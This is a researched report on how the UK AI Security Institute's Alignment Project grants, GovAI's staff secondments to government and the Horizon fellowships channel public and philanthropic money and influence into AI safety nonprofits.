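FAR.AI raised far more from donors in 2025 than it could earn from Lot 1, so money alone gave it little reason to bid. The "network and influence" that the adviser also promised is probably a better explanation. The consortium will help decide what counts as a dangerous level of capability under the AI Act, and it will brief the Commission regularly until about the start of 2029. SaferAI has the same opportunity, but the money matters more to it. SaferAI can also cite this large EU project as a reference when it next bids, possibly as a consortium leader.

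## Research grants from the Alignment Project

AISI gives research grants as well as buying tests. Its largest grant program is the Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. AISI runs the program, but companies and philanthropists supply part of the money, so a grant recipient has not necessarily received government money.

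The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants could also ask for cloud computing credits, and companies could seek venture capital.

The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) was a lot of money for such a specialized field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had spent a third as much, around $12 million, on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But that category is narrow, and Coefficient Giving's own total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year was $168 million.

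### How AISI chose the projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13.

In the first stage, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. A rejected application therefore took up much less of a small nonprofit's time than a failed bid for an EU tender would.

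AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who helped refine the proposal and budget over about four weeks. A separate panel then assessed the full applications. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors did not sit on this panel because they might have argued for the applicants they had helped. The first stage eliminated most applicants, and about 59% of the shortlisted proposals won funding.

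Each organization contributing money could also review and score applications by its own criteria, in addition to the panel's assessment. The Alignment Project therefore works partly as a shared application process for several funders, and two successful applicants may have received money from entirely different organizations.

### Who pays into the fund

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists most of the backers. They include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. The Canadian money comes through CIFAR, a research organization that governments and private donors support.

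| Backers | Type | Stated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, UKRI and ARIA | British public bodies | Not stated |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Canadian public body | Up to C$1m, about £0.5m |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian public body | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6m |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Up to £5m in computing credits |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Companies | Not stated |
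| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic and venture funders | Not stated |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million. Governments therefore provided at most 79%, or £21.4 million, and probably a good deal less, since that figure is correct only if no other company or philanthropist gave anything. If the £27 million also includes the full £5 million in Amazon credits, governments provided at most £16.4 million, or 61%. Canada's contribution, about 2% of the fund, is the only government contribution with a stated value. The British government did not state the size of its own contribution in either of its two press releases.

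Even an exact figure for the governments' share of the £27 million would not show how much of a particular grant was public money. The funding agreement is between the recipient and "the funder(s)", so one funder might pay for a whole project or several might split it. If governments provided half of the total, a nonprofit with a £450,000 grant might still have received all, some or none of it from them.

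The difference could be large for a small organization. A nonprofit with £1 million of other income, all private, might spend a £450,000 grant in one year. Public money would then make up 31% of its income if governments paid for the whole grant, 16% if they paid for half, and zero if OpenAI paid for all of it. An outsider who knew only that the nonprofit had won a grant from a British government program would probably assume 31%.

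The length of a grant is a clue to who funded it. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for projects in the program generally, so a two-year grant is less likely to have come from AISI alone. The payer's name may be less helpful. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, is helping to administer OpenAI's contribution, so a recipient might apply through a government website and receive OpenAI's money from a charity.

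This matters for METR, which does not accept funding from AI companies, and for Apollo Research, which does not take grants from companies it evaluates. Either would need to know who was funding a grant before accepting it. Other recipients benefit from not having been chosen by OpenAI, which says its contribution does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the program can fund. A researcher funded by OpenAI would still know the source of the money, but would have had less reason to write a proposal that pleased the company.

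Some of the philanthropic money might also have reached the same organizations without the Alignment Project. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences each gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. If either funds a nonprofit through the Alignment Project instead of directly, the nonprofit appears to have gained a government funder, but its money still comes from the same source.

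### Whether AISI awarded the whole £27 million

£27 million divided among 60 projects would average £450,000 each, but official descriptions differ on whether AISI had awarded the whole sum. In February 2026 AISI and the government called it the total "available", and both expected a second round that summer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 5 March, the AI minister described a consortium "distributing up to £27m" (Narayan, 2026). But in a later version of the program's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI states that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

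Most likely, £27 million was the size of the fund in February, and AISI later committed nearly all of it to the first round. OpenAI had intended its contribution for that round, and the later website describes awards that AISI had already made. If the money ran out, that would also help explain why AISI dropped its plan for a second round in 2026.

The £450,000 average is approximate because "over 60" could mean several more than 60, and the awards may include computing credits. If £5 million of the total was credits, the average cash grant was about £370,000. Recipients get the money as they complete the work, so some of what AISI had awarded by early 2026 will appear in their accounts for 2027 or later.

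The additional backers greatly increased the number of projects. At £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33, and OpenAI's contribution alone for about 12.

### Universities, Canadian grants and LawZero

AISI has named the first 60 recipients. Announcements by AISI, Stanford and CIFAR describe nine of their projects. University researchers lead eight of these, and the nonprofit LawZero leads the ninth. The nine are not a representative sample, because universities often publicize their staff's grants and AISI chose its three examples to show variety, so they are not a basis for estimating how many of the other 51 grants went to nonprofits with effective altruist origins.

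The eight university projects show how far the program reached beyond the usual AI safety groups. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that may make it easier to predict what a model will learn. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford MS&E, describes two more projects there, including one to build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. The researchers' universities have many other sources of income and do not particularly depend on Open Philanthropy.

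The other four projects are Canadian, and they are the only ones of the nine whose grant amounts are published. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. If the sums are in Canadian dollars, each grant is roughly £90,000, a fifth of the program's average. Three of the four go to researchers who hold CIFAR-funded chairs. One of them, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, will study how to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find.

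These grants are easier to classify as public money because CIFAR reserved the Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution for Canadian research. The four grants total $660,000 for the first year, so the commitment of up to $1 million would not cover all four for a second year at the same rate.

LawZero is also Canadian but is not one of the four, so its money probably came from a different backer. AISI did not name that backer or give the amount in its announcement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop what it calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

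The grant supports two parts of that system. One tracks where information on the web comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that a model can better distinguish facts from opinions. The other pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. These components communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with its own aims.

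LawZero started with about $30 million in donations. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) name Jaan Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies as donors. A short news item, *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, adds Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded.

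LawZero meets the origin criterion if Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute provided most of the $30 million, but if Schmidt provided most of it, LawZero is excluded for the same reason as FutureHouse. The total doesn't show how much each funder gave, so LawZero is best treated as a possible case.

The Alignment Project grant can't have changed LawZero's finances much. According to LawZero, a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total it had raised to over $35 million. A grant of £1 million, the usual maximum, would be under 4% of that, and an average one under 2%. If LawZero spread the $35 million over three years and spent the Alignment Project grant in one of them, an average grant would provide about 5% of that year's money and a £1 million grant about 10%. The public share would be lower if a company or foundation paid for any of the grant.

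The grant may matter more to LawZero as an endorsement than as money. LawZero already had more than 15 researchers when it launched, and a government institute's approval might help persuade other governments to fund it. But the endorsement is less convincing because Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. Redwood Research's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is also on the board. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection, but did not explain in its announcement how it handled Bengio's.

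A list of lead organizations can also omit nonprofits that do part of the work. AISI allowed joint applications but paid only the host organization, which then paid its collaborators, so a nonprofit working with a university could be as hard to trace as the recipients of Smarter Society's fund. The list can also overstate how much a nonprofit gains, because AISI usually pairs independent researchers with a sponsoring organization that receives the grant for them.

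### Planning around a short grant

Alignment Project grants cover all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries. They can also pay for rent, administration and computer systems, but only as far as these support the project. Staff training and equipment mainly for later use are not eligible. An organization that won a grant would still need donors to pay for fundraising and research outside the project.

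Recipients also need savings, because the program pays monthly in arrears and expects reports on milestones. If a nonprofit spent a £450,000 grant evenly over a year and received each payment a month after finishing that month's work, it would spend £75,000 before receiving anything. A university could easily cover that, but a nonprofit with a few weeks of reserves might not be able to. AISI offered to consider making one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

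British subsidy rules could also make it harder for nonprofits that earn much of their income from testing contracts to get public research grants. The rules cap some kinds of public support for "enterprises", meaning organizations that offer goods or services on a market. AISI told applicants that an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of such support in three financial years. That cap is lower than the program's average grant. It generally does not apply to nonprofits, but AISI warned that it may apply to any organization engaged in economic activity.

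The biggest problem for planning is uncertainty about funding after the grant ends. In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated this. AISI later said on the program's website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

For example, a nonprofit might have hired two researchers in March 2026 for a one-year project. In February it could reasonably have expected to apply that summer for money to keep them. After the change of plan, it would have had to find another funder by March 2027 or let them go. Further academic grants might not help, because AISI may not open them to nonprofits. Recipients can ask the Alignment Project for more money, but AISI does not guarantee it.

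The uncertainty makes the grant less useful for diversifying a nonprofit's funding. A nonprofit can use a one-time grant to start a project that its usual donors would not have funded, or to produce results that attract new donors. It can't safely use the grant to replace a donor who has been paying for permanent staff. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's general support for SecureBio lasts three years, at least six times as long as AISI recommended for projects it funded directly.

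### AISI's other grants

AISI's first grant program, Systemic Safety, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how society can withstand risks from the spread of AI. None of the recipients has effective altruist origins, judging by the full list in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Universities lead or take part in 17 of the projects. Of the other three, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, runs one; Newton's Tree, a healthcare AI firm, runs another; and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre runs the third with Emlyn Square.

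The program's rules partly explain this. It funded projects from British organizations working with international partners, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), and most of the nonprofits of effective altruist origin are American. The topics were also quite different from their usual work. Recipients are studying AI in courtrooms, training for workers and the privacy risks of wearable devices, among other subjects. Over 300 applicants competed, so some of these nonprofits may have applied and been rejected.

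The Challenge Fund was a better match. According to AISI's *Grants*, it opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse, and accepted applications from academic institutions and nonprofits in any country. However, the Contracts Finder notice (2025) marked the opportunity as unsuitable for charities and social enterprises, so a nonprofit that found it there might not have applied.

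Neither the notice nor AISI's description of the fund lists any recipients, so the amount that went to organizations with effective altruist origins is unknown. A £200,000 grant would be slightly less than Rethink Priorities earned from its first AISI contract. It would be a large addition to the budget of an organization like SaferAI, but less than 2% of METR's 2024 revenue.

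## Secondments and the case of GovAI

Nonprofits also lend staff to governments. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, has lent researchers to DSIT, AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. GovAI has not published who paid the researchers during these secondments. Depending on the terms, GovAI could have received some public income, or its donors could have paid several hundred thousand dollars.

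### Who pays for a secondee

Suppose a British nonprofit lends a researcher to a ministry full-time for a year. The researcher costs £90,000, including employer's taxes and pension contributions, and a civil servant in a similar job would cost £65,000. The nonprofit has £4 million of other income, all from donors.

| Who pays | Public income in the nonprofit's accounts | Cost to its donors | Public share |
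|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry reimburses everything | £90,000 | £0 | 2.2% |
| Ministry reimburses what a civil servant would cost | £65,000 | £25,000 | 1.6% |
| Nonprofit pays | £0 | £90,000 | 0% |
| Ministry employs the researcher for the year | £0 | £0 | 0% |

The first and last arrangements both leave the nonprofit with £4 million for its other work, but only the first gives it a public share above zero. Even that share would not appear in the accounts if the nonprofit subtracted the reimbursement from its salary costs instead of recording it as income.

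Full reimbursement does little to protect a nonprofit against losing a donor. The £90,000 pays a researcher working for the ministry, so none of it funds the nonprofit's own research or rent. When the secondment ends, the reimbursement stops and the nonprofit has to cover the returning researcher's salary itself.

If the nonprofit pays, its donors fund a year of skilled work for the state. They may think this is good value, because the researcher learns how officials make decisions and the ministry gets help it might not have been able to afford. But the nonprofit's accounts would probably list the £90,000 under staff costs, indistinguishable from the salary of a researcher who had not been seconded.

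DSIT has published the terms of one scheme, the DSIT Fellowship for 2026/27. Fellows work part-time in a DSIT team for 12 months and remain employees of their home organizations. DSIT reimburses the employer for that time, up to the equivalent civil service pay band, as in the second row of the table. It advertises the scheme to employers as "zero-cost", which is true only if they pay no more than the civil service does. In the example above, two days a week would cost the ministry £26,000 and the donors £10,000.

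One of the placements, for a "Frontier AI Fellow", sounds suitable for a GovAI researcher, but applicants need a tie to one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK, and GovAI is not among them. GovAI was also sending people to DSIT before this round of the scheme, so GovAI and DSIT may have agreed on terms different from the scheme's.

### GovAI's secondments

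GovAI began in 2016, spent its first years at the University of Oxford, and now has its main office in London. It studies AI policy and trains people for jobs in the field. Its secondments are mainly for research scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions and numbered 15 in 2025.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the number of staff on secondment increased in 2025, with some going part-time and others full-time to institutions including DSIT and the OECD. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) contains almost the same sentence about 2024, so either the number rose two years in a row or GovAI reused the text. Some staff also spent time at AISI in 2024. The only headcount in either report is for the OECD, where two people supported the Strategic Foresight Unit.

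GovAI writes that it "supports" secondments and that it "hosted" the two people who went to the OECD. This wording suggests that the secondees stayed on GovAI's payroll, but it does not show whether the OECD or DSIT reimbursed GovAI for any of their pay.

In an earlier secondment, Markus Anderljung, now GovAI's director of policy and research, worked at the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. GovAI does not say who paid for that secondment either. Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Government experience is useful for such a role, so GovAI may have benefited from the secondment even if it received no money.

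GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff. That $7.1 million paid for an average of about 35 full-time staff and about 80 fellows who each stayed three months, so a full-time researcher probably cost roughly $150,000 a year.

If the equivalent of five researchers were away for the whole year, which is probably a high guess, full reimbursement would have brought in $750,000, or about 6% of GovAI's spending. If all 15 research scholars had spent the year in government at the hosts' expense, reimbursement would have covered only 19%. If the hosts paid nothing for the five researchers, GovAI's donors funded $750,000 worth of work for government, more than twice the value of NIST's order with SecureBio.

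### GovAI's donors and accounts

GovAI's known funding is philanthropic. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to it worth $13.0 million between 2020 and February 2025. On this evidence GovAI meets the origin criterion, although the list does not cover its first years at Oxford. Its former fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, also has close ties to effective altruism. Effective Ventures UK's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) describes the work of the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of its projects.

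GovAI left Effective Ventures in 2024 and almost doubled its spending the next year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's spending | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Grants on Open Philanthropy's list | $3.5m | $3.44m, all in February |
| Those grants as a share of spending | 58% | 29% |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |

The fall from 58% to 29% may not reflect diversification. Open Philanthropy's list stops in February 2025, so it omits any later grants that year, which would raise the second percentage. Grants from either year may also cover more than one year of spending.

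GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, and donors who gave through the websites Giving What We Can and Every.org as its funders for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant was $756,000, including $696,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, or about 6% of GovAI's spending. That grant and Open Philanthropy's February grants would cover all but $7.7 million of the year's spending. Reimbursed salaries could account for only a small part of the rest, so most of it must have come from other donations, later grants from Coefficient, or savings.

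GovAI also planned to diversify its funding mainly through philanthropy. At the start of 2025 it wanted to rely less on a "relatively small number of donors" and expected to hire a professional fundraiser to find more. It did not mention seeking government contracts or grants as part of this effort. That makes sense, because a ministry is an awkward funder for policy research that may criticize it. Government contracts would also pay for specified work, whereas GovAI changes its research priorities as AI develops.

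GovAI does not name any government among its 2025 funders, but this doesn't prove that it had no public income. It was thanking funders for "commitments and donations", and a reimbursed salary is neither. Nor would the list necessarily include fees. GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, and GovAI does not say whether anyone paid for them. (Its subcontract in the FAR.AI consortium came later.)

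The two annual reports give GovAI's total spending but not its income, so they are not enough to calculate the public share of that income. The American charity's Form 990 may not be enough either, because GovAI's British arm is a separate nonprofit company that the charity controls. If DSIT reimbursed the salary of someone in the London office, the money would probably go to the British company, whose income the American return would normally leave out.

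Audited accounts that combined the two organizations would include the reimbursement. GovAI completed its first audit in 2025, covering the 2024 accounts, but the auditors would not necessarily have required a separate line for a reimbursement of, say, £65,000 in an organization that spent $6 million. The notes to the accounts might be more useful than the totals.

### What the British government discloses

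Government records are another possible source, but DSIT, the most relevant department, has no central list of secondments. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that DSIT's individual business units arranged secondments and kept the data on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

The Cabinet Office has tried to collect such data from all departments, including the names of the organizations involved where available. In January 2026 it refused to publish the names. The minister, Anna Turley, said there were so few records that the data could identify individuals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026).

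This is a reasonable concern for an organization as small as GovAI. If DSIT reported that it had reimbursed GovAI for one secondee, colleagues could work out that person's salary. But the government could name the employers without giving the sums. The energy department answered a similar question in June 2026 by listing organizations that had borrowed its civil servants, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026).

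DSIT's monthly lists of payments above £25,000 may not show secondment payments, because an employer that claimed £65,000 a year in quarterly invoices would receive £16,250 at a time.

A freedom of information request would be more direct. Someone used one to ask the Office for National Statistics (ONS) about its secondees since July 2024. The questions included each person's home organization and whether the ONS had paid the secondee or reimbursed the employer, according to ONS's *FOI reference*. DSIT's answers to the same questions could show who paid for GovAI's staff there, unless it withheld them to protect privacy. The British freedom of information law does not apply to the OECD.

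Others have objected to secondments into DSIT from organizations with no particular link to effective altruism. The Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty all placed staff in the department, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI program, then lent that person back to do the same job. Critics feared that the government was outsourcing AI policy.

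Faculty has also sold AI work to DSIT, so an employee seconded there could learn what the department plans to buy next. This conflict would exist even if DSIT reimbursed the whole salary. The concern with GovAI is more about policy. A GovAI researcher at DSIT may work on rules that some GovAI colleagues are trying to influence, while others advise AI companies on their safety policies. If DSIT reimbursed the researcher's salary, at least the money would not come from donors with views on those rules.

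### The Horizon fellowships

In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service uses philanthropic money to place people in government. It trains fellows with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Open Philanthropy was its first funder.

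When donors pay the salary of a fellow in a Senate office, the office gets a staff member for free and Horizon receives no income from the government. The effect on public money is the same as in the third row of the first table. The fellowships therefore don't diversify Horizon's funding. They also make the office somewhat dependent on philanthropy, because it would lose the fellow if the donors stopped paying.

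In October 2023 Politico criticized the arrangement. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the article, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that the fellows had close ties to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from more immediate problems.

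They were also concerned about the donor's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, which could gain or lose a great deal from the rules Congress was discussing. Fortune described the influence as covert.

Criticism also came from the political right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that fellows had at times worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals. It noted that many in the movement support limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

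Horizon's supporters argue that lawmakers need the help. Congress had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and Horizon's founders wanted it to have more people who understood AI and biotechnology. Outside groups, including scientific societies, had also been paying for congressional fellows for decades before Horizon existed. Any objection to private funding would apply to those programs as well, though their donors may have less at stake in a particular bill.

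Founders Pledge, itself close to effective altruism, recommends donating to Horizon. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the program so far had stayed in policy or public service. It presents this as a success, which it is for a program meant to bring technical experts into government. A critic could use the same figure to argue that the donors' influence outlasts the fellowships.

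Donors can affect policy this way without telling any fellow what to do. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy profiled Horizon, most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and only one worked on space. AI and biosecurity were also priorities for Open Philanthropy. An office that wanted free help with housing or farm policy could not get it from Horizon. But the office supervises the fellow, and elected members decide how to vote. To show that donors had changed a law, a critic would need to trace a provision to a fellow's advice and show that the office would have chosen differently without it.

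Congress could remove much of the conflict by paying for the fellows itself. Fifteen fellows at $100,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, which is trivial for the federal government but not for a single Senate office with a fixed staff budget. Horizon could still select and train the fellows, so the donors would keep some influence over who applied, but the fellows' pay would no longer depend on the donors.

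### Staff who leave for government

AISI has also gained expertise from these nonprofits by hiring their former employees. Unlike a secondee, who normally returns to the nonprofit, someone who takes a permanent job at AISI leaves the nonprofit's payroll for good. The nonprofit receives nothing in return, as with the 2023 taskforce's recruits.

Jade Leung is the most prominent former GovAI employee in the British government. Leung spent almost three years as GovAI's head of research and partnerships before joining OpenAI in 2021 (UKTN, 2025), then left OpenAI in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, dividing the week between the two jobs.

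GovAI's income did not change at any of these steps, but it may have benefited from having a former colleague in a senior position who knows what it can do and may be more willing to listen to it. GovAI and AISI worked together on research into safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, and held a joint conference in November 2024. Leung spoke at a GovAI event a year later. None of this is improper, and AISI would have good reasons to work with GovAI even if Leung had never worked there. But if AISI ever gave GovAI a large contract without competition, it would need to explain how it had handled the connection.

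Most people who move from GovAI to government are much more junior. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, some in government and others at companies or think tanks. Fellows from 2024 went to DSIT, the EU AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, and at least one from 2025 went to AISI.

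Governments get these recruits without paying for their training. A recruitment agency would charge a fee to find a candidate, but GovAI's donors cover the cost of selecting, paying and supervising the fellows. As the program fills more government jobs, donors spend more on work that benefits the state. GovAI expected to host around 100 fellows in 2026, so their costs were likely to rise.
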